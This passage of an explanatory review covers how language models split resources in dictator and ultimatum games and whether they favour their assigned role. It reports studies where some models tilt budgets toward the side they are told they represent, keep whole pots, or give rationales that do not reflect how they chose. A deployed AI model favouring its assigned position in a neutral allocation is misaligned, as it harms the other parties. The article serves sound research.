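# Do language models divide resources impartially or favor the role they are assigned?

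## The games, the roles and how self-favoring is measured

To find out how a large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude divides resources, researchers write a prompt (the text the model responds to) that describes something to share, often an imaginary $100, and the model's role. Then they record who gets what. Most of the tests come from experimental economics, where researchers have spent more than forty years watching people divide real money in laboratories.

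A model's allocations show how generous it is. They can also show whether it favors its own side, but only if the researcher varies which side it is assigned, and not every experiment does. A model that gives away half the money in a simple game may still favor whichever department it is assigned to head when it divides a budget.

The allocator decides how to divide the resource. A recipient gets part of it and may also be the allocator. A bystander is an allocator who gets nothing from the division. The assigned role is the position the prompt gives the model, such as proposer or head of department A. A stake is what that role gains or loses from the decision.

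### Three ways to divide something

In the dictator game, the allocator splits a fixed sum with one other person and keeps the rest. The recipient has no say and cannot retaliate, so fear of a bad reaction cannot explain a gift. An allocator who cared only about money would give nothing, but about 64% of the allocators in Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 131 papers gave something. The average gift was about 28% of the sum across all allocators, and those who gave averaged more than 40%. *Benevolent Dictators* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses the 28% figure as the human benchmark for language models. The replication record in FORRT's *Dictator games* lists one reanalysis, by Zhang and Ortmann (2014), who found the meta-analysis robust except in its treatment of games where the allocator may also take money from the recipient.

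In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the split. In the notation of *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), the proposer divides a sum *p* into *x* for the proposer and *y* for the responder, with *x* + *y* = *p*. The responder then sets δ to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), and the two players earn δ*x* and δ*y*, so a rejection leaves both with nothing. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount and the proposer would offer the smallest one possible.

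*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered an average of 40.4% of the sum and responders rejected an average of 16.2% of offers. Average offers in individual studies ranged from 26% among participants in Peru to 51% in one Japanese sample. The size of the sum had little effect, since going from the smallest to the largest in the data lowered the share offered by less than six percentage points. According to Güth and Kocher, the most common offer is an equal split, and acceptance falls quickly toward zero once offers drop below 20%.

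People offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, and the responder's veto explains much of the gap better than generosity does. Güth and Kocher note that, given how often real responders reject low offers, a proposer earns the most by offering between 40% and half. A greedy proposer who understands people would thus make about the same offer as a fair one, so a near-equal offer from a model in the proposer's role is not enough to show that the model is impartial.

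Tasks with several people and several goods bring a different difficulty, because people may value the goods differently. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave models ten such problems, taken from a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe gave to people in 2007. The allocator distributes a few indivisible objects, sometimes along with money. In most of the problems the allocator is a bystander, but in two the allocator is also a recipient.

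A small example from Hosseini and Khanna shows why "fair" is ambiguous here. There are three goods and two people. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. The allocator could choose any of these:

- Good 3 to the first person, good 1 to the second, and good 2 to nobody. Each ends up with something worth 35 to them. This is *equitable*: the gap between the two is as small as possible.
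- Good 1 to the first person, good 2 to the second, and good 3 to nobody. The values are 45 and 40, and neither would rather have the other's good. This is *envy-free*.
- Good 1 to the first person and the other two to the second, for values of 45 and 65. No other division leaves the worse-off person with more, which makes this the *maximin* choice.
- Goods 1 and 3 to the first person and good 2 to the second, for values of 80 and 40. The total, 120, is the highest available.

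Across the ten problems, the most common type of human answer was a perfectly equal division that met none of the other standards, though it made up only 12.4% of answers. Herreiner and Puppe also found no significant difference between people's answers as bystanders and as recipients. This may be partly because the questionnaire asked for the fairest division. In the experiments described below, where people divide cash, position matters a good deal.

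### Impartial, equal and generous

An allocator is impartial if it chooses the same allocation whichever position it holds. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for language models, which gives a model the same problem with no assigned identity and then with one identity or another, and checks whether its judgment changes. The definition does not specify which allocation the model should choose. In the example above, a bystander could defend any of the four divisions, and so could an impartial recipient, as long as they would defend the same one in the other person's position.

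Impartiality therefore does not require equal shares. In *Fair Shares* (Konow, 2000), pairs of students stuffed letters into envelopes and earned money for a joint account, which somebody then divided. Konow's "accountability principle" holds that people deserve shares in proportion to what they control, here the number of letters, and that luck should not count. Person *i*'s fair share is (*x*ᵢ / *X*) × *Y*, where *x*ᵢ is the number of letters they prepared, *X* is the pair's total and *Y* is the money in the account. If one student prepares 12 letters and the other 8, at 50 cents each, the account holds $10 and the fair division is $6 and $4. If both prepare ten letters but the experimenter arbitrarily credits one of them at a higher rate, the fair division is equal. An allocator who follows this rule from every position is impartial, even when the resulting shares are unequal.

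Generosity is also different from impartiality. A model that gave away $70 of $100 as a dictator but split $100 evenly between two strangers would be very generous but not impartial, because it would keep $20 less for itself than it would give each stranger.

A *role effect* is any change in an allocation that comes from changing only the model's assigned role. *Self-favoring* is a role effect that benefits the position the model holds. The generous dictator shows the opposite role effect, which disadvantages the position the model holds.

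### Two departments and 100 units

Suppose a researcher asks a model to divide a budget of 100 units between two departments, A and B. The researcher uses three versions of the prompt, which differ only in whether the model is a bystander, the head of A or the head of B. The table shows how many units three imaginary models give A in each version.

| | Model is a bystander | Model heads A | Model heads B | Average self-favoring |
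|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilts toward its own side | 50 | 60 | 45 | 7.5 |
| Always gives A more | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Tilts against its own side | 50 | 40 | 60 | −10 |

As head of A, the model in the top row keeps 60, which is 10 more than it gave A as a bystander. As head of B, it leaves A with 45 and keeps 55, which is 5 more than it gave B as a bystander. The average of 10 and 5 is 7.5.

In general, if *a*₀ is A's share when the model is a bystander, and *a*A and *a*B are A's shares when the model heads A and B, then self-favoring is *a*A − *a*₀ in A and *a*₀ − *a*B in B. The average of the two is (*a*A − *a*B) / 2. Because *a*₀ cancels out, a researcher who only wants the average can get it by having the model head each department in turn. The bystander run is still useful because it shows how the model divides resources when it heads neither department, and that this model favors itself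 twice as strongly in A as in B.

The model in the middle row is the most likely to be misread. It keeps 60 as head of A and 40 as head of B, so a researcher who tested it in only one role might call it selfish or self-sacrificing, depending on the role. Its own position makes no difference, because A gets the extra 10 units either way, perhaps because of the letter itself or because A comes first in the prompt. Such effects are a realistic concern because Hosseini and Khanna found that models' answers changed with the order in which the prompt listed the goods or the people.

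This model is impartial between its own positions by the definition above, but 60 isn't necessarily a good answer. It may be reasonable if A has more staff, but it is arbitrary if the departments are identical. Swapping the names and the order while keeping the facts about each department the same can show whether the facts explain the split. If the extra units still go to the department with the same name or the one listed first, the model has a label or order bias.

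A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one answer per role isn't enough. A gap of 7.5 units between roles means little unless it is clearly larger than the variation within each role. Hosseini and Khanna queried each model 100 times on each problem. Einwiller and colleagues ran ten neutral wordings of their dictator prompt ten times each.

### Why a dictator game needs a bystander

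In the dictator game, the recipient makes no decisions, so researchers cannot swap the model into the other role and compare its choices. They see only how much the model keeps when it holds the money. A model that keeps 70 out of 100 may be favoring itself by 20, or it may give 70 to whichever player the prompt mentions first, even when dividing money between two strangers. Einwiller and colleagues always asked the model to divide money between itself and a participant, so their results measure generosity and cannot show a role effect.

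Croson and Konow (2009), in *Social Preferences and Moral Biases*, point out that a typical human gift of 30% is hard to interpret alone. If an uninvolved person would split the money evenly, then 50% is the better measure of what people think is fair, and self-interest accounts for the 20-point difference. They call this kind of gap a moral bias.

They then measured it in an experiment. In the version easiest to compare with the department example, chance divided $10 between two students, and then one person divided another $20 between them. That person was either one of the two students or an outsider, who was paid a flat $20 whatever the decision. Students with a stake gave the other student $8.23 on average, while outsiders gave that same student $10.13. The difference of $1.90 is 9.5 units on a scale of 100, a little more than the tilt of the first imaginary model. The outsiders' allocations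 also varied far less, with a standard deviation of $0.41, against $2.45 for the students with a stake.

A good bystander must have no position in the group and no payoff from the decision. *Whose Impartiality* (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2013) compared several kinds of supposedly neutral judge. Detached observers proposed significantly fairer redistributions than "involved spectators", who knew their own position in the experimental society and tended to favor people in the same position. This suggests that "You work in department A, but this decision does not affect you" is a poor bystander prompt for a model.

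People with a stake in the outcome can also change their minds about which rule to use. *Spectators versus stakeholders with or without veil of ignorance* reports an experiment in which participants chose the principle for dividing money, such as rewarding talent or effort. Once they knew how each principle would affect them, most picked or switched to the one that paid them best.

A person who makes a self-favoring split may be taking more than they believe is fair, or may have come to believe that a larger share is fair. Konow tried to separate the two by having dictators divide their own pair's earnings and then, without warning, the earnings of two strangers in matching circumstances. Dictators who had convinced themselves they deserved more should give the larger share to the stranger in their old position, while those who had knowingly taken more than was fair should divide the strangers'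 earnings fairly. Konow concluded that self-deception played a substantial part. A model's allocation is ambiguous in the same way, because the assigned role may change which division the model labels fair, or only which one it picks.

### What a model might be favoring

"Self" is easy to define for a person dividing cash in a laboratory, but for a model it could mean any of four things, each of which needs its own comparison.

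- **Its assigned position.** The prompt puts the model at the head of department A, and A's share goes up. Swapping the model between A and B tests for this.
- **Its principal**, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) is about dictator and ultimatum games in which the model plays for a human. Any extra money the model secures there belongs to that human. To isolate this kind of favoritism, a researcher keeps the model's job the same and changes whom it works for.
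- **Its assigned group.** The model learns that it belongs to group A and then divides money between two other people, one from each group. It gains nothing either way. The comparison is with a model that belongs to group B, or to neither.
- **Itself as a system.** A company asks a model whether to keep using it or switch to a competitor. Here the thing the model might favor is the actual software, and the comparison is with the same choice between two other systems.

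One sentence in a prompt can combine several of these. "You are the head of department A" assigns a position, implies a principal (the department) and arguably creates a group. If adding that sentence changes the split, the change is a role effect, but the sentence alone isn't enough to tell which part caused it.

Self-favoring, as measured here, describes how a model's allocations change with its role. Whether that change is a fault is a separate judgment that depends on the model's job. A seller's agent that asks for a high price is doing what the seller wants, but the same bias is a problem in a model that two departments have asked for a neutral budget.

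### Money that exists only in the prompt

In nearly all of these experiments, the model's payoff exists only as text. One dictator prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) has the model choose a whole number *x* to give the other player and calls the remainder "the amount you keep for yourself". The model has no account to hold the money and nothing to spend it on. Neuman argues more broadly that an ordinary chatbot owns no property, supports no family and holds no office, so it has no lasting stake in how resources are divided.

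Using imaginary money weakens comparisons between models and people. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded ultimatum studies with hypothetical money, so their 40.4% describes people who stood to lose real cash. A model that gives away half of an imaginary $100 gives up nothing, so its 50% doesn't show that it is more generous than the people who gave 28%.

The lack of a real payoff is a much smaller problem when comparing a model's own roles. The money is imaginary whether the model heads department A, heads department B or heads neither, so the missing payoff cannot by itself produce a difference between roles. A difference shows that words about the model's position changed its answer, but not that the model wants money, since it may be imitating how department heads argue in the text it learned from. If a company puts the same words in a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives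 before its task) and lets the model set the real budget, the people in department B lose the same units whatever the model's motive.

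## How much models give when they alone decide

In most dictator games with neutral instructions, language models give away half the money. People give 28% on average, so the models look more generous, although their money is imaginary. But some models keep everything, and others give most of it away. Rewording the game without changing the payoffs can also greatly alter how much the same model gives.

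### Even splits under neutral instructions

Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models, among them GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Qwen model. In their standard task, the model divided $10 between itself and "a participant", under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, using eight of each. For each setting, they collected up to 100 answers per model, spread over ten neutral wordings. The models answered in free text, and each model then reread its own answer and reported how much it had kept. The researchers dropped refusals and unusable reports, so the results cover only answers with a clear split.

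Most of the models typically split the money 50/50, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When they didn't, they tended to give more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, but Qwen was more likely than the others to keep over half. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the generosity may come from biases from training, the models' lack of goals of their own, or fairness being a safe default answer, but their data cannot separate these explanations.

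Earlier studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now mostly of historical interest. Brookins and DeBacker reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 leaned toward fair splits, and other researchers took similar results as a sign that models could stand in for human subjects. The models in this section are newer, but most date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages will not describe current systems. How the results depend on the prompt is more likely to hold for newer models.

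### Who receives the money, and who gives the advice

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran a slightly different dictator game on ten models whose weights anyone can download. The allocator offers a share of the pot, and the recipient can accept or reject it. If the recipient rejects it, the allocator keeps everything, so the recipient cannot punish a low offer.

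The game had three versions. In one, the model is Player A and divides the pot with Player B. In another, the user writes in the first person about a pot that "must be divided between us", which makes the user the recipient. In the third, the model advises Player A. The table shows the percentage of the pot that seven of the models offered in each version when the prompt did not ask for a rationale, as estimated from the paper's regressions.

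| Model | As Player A, to Player B | To the user | Advising Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 54 | 51 | 53 |
| Phi 4 | 45 | 54 | 52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45 | 46 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 51 | 29 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 44 | 16 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column is the closest these studies come to a bystander test. Scout and the two Mistral Small models keep nearly everything for Player A as advisers but give away about half as Player A. They may be sacrificing themselves, but the difference in prompts alone could also explain this result, because only the adviser prompt includes a reminder that Player A's objective is to get the most points.

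The other two columns have a similar problem. Cook and colleagues describe the contrast as first person versus third person, but the recipient changes too. If the models were simply trying to please the user, they should have offered the user more than they offered Player B. Maverick did, but both Mistral Small models offered the user much less.

Some of the even splits may also reflect reasoning that belongs to the ultimatum game. When Cook and colleagues asked for reasons, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game because the proposer loses money if the offer is rejected, but here the allocator keeps the whole pot after a rejection. More generally, the models' explanations mixed talk of fairness with knowledge of the experimental literature.

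Gemma 3 seems to have followed the incentives more closely. Cook and colleagues also ran a "pie game", in which the allocator cuts the pot in two and the other player chooses a piece. A selfish allocator should cut it evenly, because the other player will take the larger piece. Gemma 3 cut the pot evenly in this game but gave nothing in the dictator game, and its explanations appealed to "rational self-interest". The other models also cut the pie roughly in half, but that game alone can't distinguish fairness from self-interest.

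### Why disliking inequality predicts half or nothing

Economists often describe choices like these with a utility function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For two people it is:

U = own payoff − α × (shortfall behind the other) − β × (lead over the other)

Here α measures how much the allocator dislikes having less than the other person, and β how much they dislike having more. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. A purely selfish allocator has α = β = 0.

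Suppose the pot is 100 and the allocator gives away *g*. If *g* is at most 50, the allocator keeps 100 − *g* and leads by 100 − 2*g*, so

U = (100 − *g*) − β(100 − 2*g*) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)*g*.

Each unit the allocator gives away reduces their own share by 1 and their lead by 2, so their utility changes by 2β − 1. If β is above 0.5, giving raises their utility until the split is even, so they give half. If β is below 0.5, giving lowers their utility, so they keep everything. At exactly 0.5, they are indifferent between keeping everything, splitting evenly, and any split in between.

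Beyond 50 the allocator falls behind by 2*g* − 100, and

U = (100 − *g*) − α(2*g* − 100).

Each further unit given now changes utility by −(1 + 2α). As long as α is not negative, this is a loss, because the allocator has less money and is further behind. The function therefore never predicts a gift of more than half. The table gives the utilities for two allocators who both have an α of 0.5.

| Amount given | Utility if β = 0.4 | Utility if β = 0.6 |
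|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 54 | 46 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 |

This fits Gemma 3's zeros and the many even splits, but not the gifts of more than half that Einwiller and colleagues often saw from Grok, Gemini and Llama. To allow for those gifts, a utility function must count the other person's money as a benefit in itself. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses such a function. It predicts that an allocator who values the other person's money more than their own and does not mind inequality much will give away everything. It still does not predict a gift of 70, because every unit past the halfway point has the same effect on utility.

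Cook and colleagues account for in-between answers by adding randomness. The allocator chooses among shares in steps of ten percentage points, with probability proportional to exp(U/λ), where U is measured as a fraction of the pot. When λ is small, the allocator nearly always picks the share with the highest U, and its choices become more random as λ grows. They then look for the values of α, β and λ that make a model's actual offers most likely.

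Their paper swaps the two Greek letters and reports logarithms. Converted to the notation used here, β is about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and between about 1.5 (Phi 4) and 3.7 (OLMo 2) for the other eight models they could estimate. They could not estimate β for Gemma 3, whose answers were all zero. They cite a meta-analysis that puts both weights between 0.4 and 0.5 for people, and conclude that most of the models are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

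A β above 1 would be a strange preference, since it means that an allocator who is ahead would rather destroy a dollar than keep it. The dictator game is not enough to establish that a model has this preference, because very different parameter values predict the same behavior. For example, β = 1.5, α = 2 and λ = 0.3, which are close to the estimates for Phi 4, imply exactly the same probability for every possible gift as β = 0.8, α = 0.25 and λ = 0.09. The probabilities depend only on (2β − 1)/λ for gifts below half and (1 + 2α)/λ for gifts above half, and both ratios are the same in the two cases. Offers can show that a model's β is above 0.5, which is already higher than the human average, but they cannot show how far above, and the size of β matters for impartiality.

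### Larger pots

People tend to give a smaller share when there is more money to divide. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested whether ten models do the same, with pots from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. They adapted their instructions from a 2011 ultimatum experiment in northeast India, where 20,000 rupees was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Each model answered 300 times at each pot size, half the time after reading that it already owned 493 rupees.

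The 2011 researchers worded their instructions to encourage low offers, and Polachek and colleagues kept that feature. In their dictator prompt, they ask the model to respond as a human, promise it cash, and point out that it will earn the most by giving the other player as little as possible. A low gift may therefore show only that the model responded to this hint.

The table shows the average percentage given to the other player. It leaves out the three oldest models. For two of the remaining models, the paper's identifier does not match the name, so the table gives both.

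| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 46.1 | 42.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.1 (identifier: GPT-5) | 45.7 | 38.5 | 12.7 | 26.7 | 46.8 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25.4 | 47.0 | 30.9 | 44.8 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 13.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (identifier: Opus 4.5) | 4.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
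| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of these models gives a steadily smaller share as the pot grows, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus come closest. GPT-5.1 gives nearly half of the smallest and largest pots but only an eighth of the 2,000-rupee pot in the middle, a pattern that is hard to explain by any view about fairness. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly 20% of the 2,000 rupees in all 300 answers, and exactly half of the pots of 20, 200 and 200,000. Asking the same question hundreds of times gave a very precise average here, but one specific to the amount in the prompt.

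In Einwiller and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a larger share when the amount was larger, the opposite of what people do. Testing a model with one sum of money, whether $10 or $1 million, therefore shows little about what it would do with another.

The hint about the minimum offer may explain why Opus and DeepSeek-R1 gave so little. In Einwiller and colleagues' neutral test, an older Claude model and a different DeepSeek model stayed close to a 50/50 split. But the models differed as well as the prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the hint made the difference. The hint did not make every model give little, since GPT-4o gave more than 40% at every pot size.

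### The same payoffs in different words

Companies usually give their chatbots a long system prompt. Einwiller and colleagues tested four of these, from DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini, on all eight models. Short prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference, with Mixtral as the main exception. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini much more generous, while the Claude prompt had no significant effect on any model. So two products built on the same model could divide money differently because of system prompts written for general use.

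The units also affected how much models gave. Some unit changes altered the value at stake, since ten liters of water is not worth the same as ten dollars. But Gemini was also far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency.

The models' choices changed more when Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as an ordinary transaction with the same payoff structure. In one version, a landlord can cut a tenant's rent by any share, and collects the full rent if the tenant refuses. In another, the user has yen to exchange and can sell them at a discount to a friend or acquaintance. In a third, a currency trader can offer a discount to an institutional buyer. Phi 4 and OLMo 2, which had given about half of the pot before, recommended rent cuts of roughly 16% and 22%. Neither Llama 4 model offered a discount in the currency versions.

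The effect varied. Phi 4 still suggested a discount of about 53% on the yen, and Gemma 3, which had given nothing in the plain dictator game, recommended a 13% rent cut. In the main yen prompt, whether the buyer was the user's best friend or an acquaintance made almost no difference.

Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguises lower offers partly by steering the models away from what they know about the dictator game, and partly by making the other person seem more distant. They describe the models' apparent fairness as fragile. A simpler explanation is that a pot that "must be divided between us" does not yet belong to anyone, whereas the landlord owns the flat and the trader owns the currency. Someone with nothing at stake could reasonably recommend half in the first case and nothing in the others, and Konow's accountability principle would support the same answers if the trader had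 earned the money. Most of the disguised prompts also ask what somebody else should do, so they change the model's role along with the story. The lower offers show that a model's generosity in the laboratory game is a poor guide to its advice about rent, but not that the model was selfish all along.

Assigning a persona had little effect on how much most models gave. Cook and colleagues gave models 60 fictional American identities, with details such as age, occupation and education. The identities explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in any other model's. One model playing an accountant still offered 45%, but justified it in the language of accounting.

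Emotional cues can also change how much a model gives. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model gave reliably more when the researchers steered it toward sadness, and experiments with people have found a similar effect. From the recipient's point of view this is arbitrary, because the allocator's mood has no bearing on how much they should get.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much such effects matter overall. They wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic games, changing the story and style but not the payoffs, and gave them to four models. They fitted a simple formula to a model's answers on some of the versions, to predict its choice from the amounts of money involved. They then applied the formula to a version left out of the fitting, and compared it with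 a formula fitted directly to that version.

Their score runs from 0, when the two formulas perform identically, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Choices between lotteries scored 0.052 on average. The dictator game scored 0.525, level with a game about trust and higher than the other five. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average score across all seven games but slightly raised the dictator game's score, with an increase of 0.121 for Gemma 3 12B. A rule for how a model gives, learned from one set of wordings, may therefore fail on the next. The score is a worst-case measure and does not translate into dollars, so 0.525 does not mean that gifts changed by half the pot. Any test for a role effect should keep the wording fixed when it changes the role, and repeat the comparison in many wordings.

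### What an even split leaves open

An impartial allocator that sees no relevant difference between two people will often split $100 evenly, and so will one that favors itself but has a β above 0.5. The two sets of Fehr–Schmidt values that predicted identical dictator choices are an example of this.

Suppose two people, A and B, have $50 each and another $20 is available. Only A can receive it, and if the allocator turns it down, nobody gets it. The allocator is either A or B.

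With β = 0.8 and α = 0.25, the allocator accepts the money as A, because 70 − 0.8 × 20 = 54, which is more than 50. As B, it turns the money down, because 50 − 0.25 × 20 = 45, which is less than 50. The allocator favors itself, since it takes the $20 when it would receive the money but denies it to the other person, even though accepting would cost it nothing.

With β = 1.5 and α = 2, the allocator turns the money down in both positions. Accepting would lower its utility from 50 to 40 as A and from 50 to 10 as B. Refusing is wasteful but impartial. These two allocators would be indistinguishable in a dictator game.

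An allocator may also split money evenly to follow a norm, regardless of how much it values each person's money. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* draws on a theory in which equal splitting is a social norm and breaking it causes psychological discomfort. The discomfort grows with the distance from an equal split and with how strongly the person is inclined to follow rules. A language model's training data presumably includes many descriptions of this norm, so the model could reproduce it without weighing anyone's interests.

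One way to find out would be to give the model a case in which equal shares are hard to defend. In Konow's example, one student prepares 12 letters and the other 8. A model that divides the earnings by contribution from either student's position is impartial. A model that always divides them equally is also impartial but ignores the work. A model that divides by contribution when it has prepared more letters, and equally when it has prepared fewer, is choosing its principle to suit its role. All three could give $50 in an ordinary dictator game, because nobody earned the money.

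Some direct evidence also suggests that simple allocation tasks are a weak guide to behavior elsewhere. Abels and colleagues gave three models from 2026 15 choice tasks, many of them about dividing money, and estimated how much weight each model put on its own payoff, the other person's payoff, inequality and the environment. The same models then played three games about shared resources, in which the best choice for the model could be worse for its partner or the environment. The weights from the choice tasks did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. Weights estimated from one of the games were more useful and helped predict choices in the other two.

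## How proposers and responders behave in the ultimatum game

The responder's veto can make an equal split the best offer even for a selfish proposer. Suppose the pot is 100 and the proposer cares only about their expected payoff, which is

(100 − offer) × chance of acceptance.

With some made-up chances of acceptance, the payoffs look like this:

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff |
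|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| 40 | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 |

An equal split earns proposers the most, but only by a small margin. If responders accepted more than five in six offers of 40, a selfish proposer would offer 40 instead.

Offers well above half are harder to explain by self-interest. An offer of 90 leaves the proposer at most 10, so a self-interested proposer would prefer it to an equal split only if they thought responders accept equal splits less than 20% of the time. That belief would be very pessimistic, since people reject only about 16% of all offers.

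### Offers with and without a veto

One way to estimate how much the risk of rejection raises a model's offer is to compare the offer with what the model gives in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. A proposer who wants money should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game. Only five of the ten models Polachek and colleagues tested offered more in the ultimatum game. The table shows averages across the five pot sizes for the seven newer models, using the paper's names for them.

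| Model | Dictator gift (%) | Ultimatum offer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.3 | 18.8 | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 37.4 | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1 | 45.3 | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0 | 36.7 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 34.7 | −11.5 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6 | 5.1 | −29.5 |

GPT-5.1 makes consistently fair-looking offers in the ultimatum game, between 42% and 50% at every pot size. But it offers 43% of 2,000 rupees when the other player has a veto and gives only 13% when they don't, so most of that 43% seems to be a response to the veto. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning explicitly takes the risk of rejection into account. In one example, it cites people's tendency to reject offers below 20% and then offers 5 rupees out of 20. Its most common offer, however, was a single rupee.

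The negative differences are harder to explain, because neither a generous proposer nor a selfish one has a reason to offer less when the other player can veto the offer. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models do not distinguish between the two games. Some individual results differ from the averages, though. Sonnet 4.5 offered 40% of 2,000 rupees in the ultimatum game, twice what it gave from the same amount in the dictator game.

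Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. Both include a hint to offer as little as possible, but the hint is two sentences long in the dictator prompt and five in the ultimatum prompt. The longer version adds that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. A model that follows this advice could offer less in the ultimatum game, even though low offers are risky there.

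The offers were easy to change. Adding a second request to respond as a human, near the end of the prompt, raised Kimi's ultimatum offers by an estimated 30 percentage points, about as much as its offers differed between the two games. The same request raised Opus's offers by 21 points and lowered Sonnet's by 7, to exactly 30% in every answer.

### Very generous offers and the fear of rejection

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play as both proposer and responder, with pots from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a user, and the other player was either a person or another AI. As proposers, the models named a split, and as responders, they named the lowest share they would accept. They gave a short rationale each time.

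Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns:

- **Spock mode**, named after the logical *Star Trek* character: the model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts almost anything as responder.
- **Human mode**: the model offers something close to an equal split and rejects low offers.
- **Altruistic mode**: the model gives away well over half.

The same model can switch between patterns. In one of Araujo and Uhlig's regressions, Llama 3.3 70B offers another AI 92% of a $10 pot when it plays for itself, but only 20% when it advises a user. Cook and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the dictator game, though only their adviser prompt included the goal of getting points. Araujo and Uhlig's adviser prompt has no such goal, but it introduces the task as "an economic problem", a phrase missing when the model plays for itself. That phrase alone might steer a model toward textbook game theory,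 so the contrast is weak evidence that the model puts its user ahead of itself.

Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the pot grew, Gemma 3 offered a larger share, and GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed. Offering a smaller share of a large pot can be sensible, because the responder loses more money by rejecting it. In the Indian experiment that Polachek and colleagues adapted, people offered 24% of the smallest pot but 12% of the largest, and responders became less likely to reject low offers as the pot grew.

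Many of the very generous proposals may not be "altruistic", because their rationales treated rejection as the main danger and a larger offer as a way to make it less likely. For example, Mistral 7B advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI to maximize the chance of getting something. The rationales often mentioned fairness too, but mostly as a way to get the offer accepted. In the first version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig also suggested that training models to be helpful and polite had made them too generous. In the abstract of a later revision, they say that these offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

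The risk of rejection may explain why the models offer more than half, but it doesn't make those offers good for the proposer. When both players are AIs, Llama 3.3 would accept only about 2% of a $10 pot, so its 92% offer is far more than a copy of itself would require. It behaves as if its only aim were to get the offer accepted. Araujo and Uhlig also warn that a model's rationale does not reliably show how it arrived at its number. A model may mention rejection because people usually do when they discuss this game.

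Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models do not maximize their expected payoff, but their measure is too strict to establish this for moderate offers. They assume that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25% and calculate how much more the proposer could have kept. By this standard, a proposer who offers half of 100 has forgone a third of the possible payoff, keeping 50 instead of 75. Yet a proposer who doesn't know the cutoff may be right to offer half, as in the example at the start of this section.

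For AI responders, the cutoff is the model's own average minimum, which is a problem when the offer and the minimum are both very small. GPT-5 mini forgoes an estimated 96% when it advises a user against an AI. In that case, its recommended offers and its own minimum both average about 1%, so an offer that is a fraction of a percentage point too low counts as a total loss.

The most extreme offers may be less common in consumer products. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini, whose average offers ranged from 30% to 47%. Gu attributes this to training that pulled the models toward human norms. But these products probably also differ from Araujo and Uhlig's models in size and system prompts, so the cause is uncertain.

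### What the same model will accept

Since a model can play both roles, researchers can compare its offers with the least it will accept. The two numbers don't have to match, even for a player with a single, consistent view of fairness. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula from the previous section, a responder who accepts an offer *y* below 50 gets a utility of *y* − α(100 − 2*y*). Rejecting gives 0, so the responder accepts when

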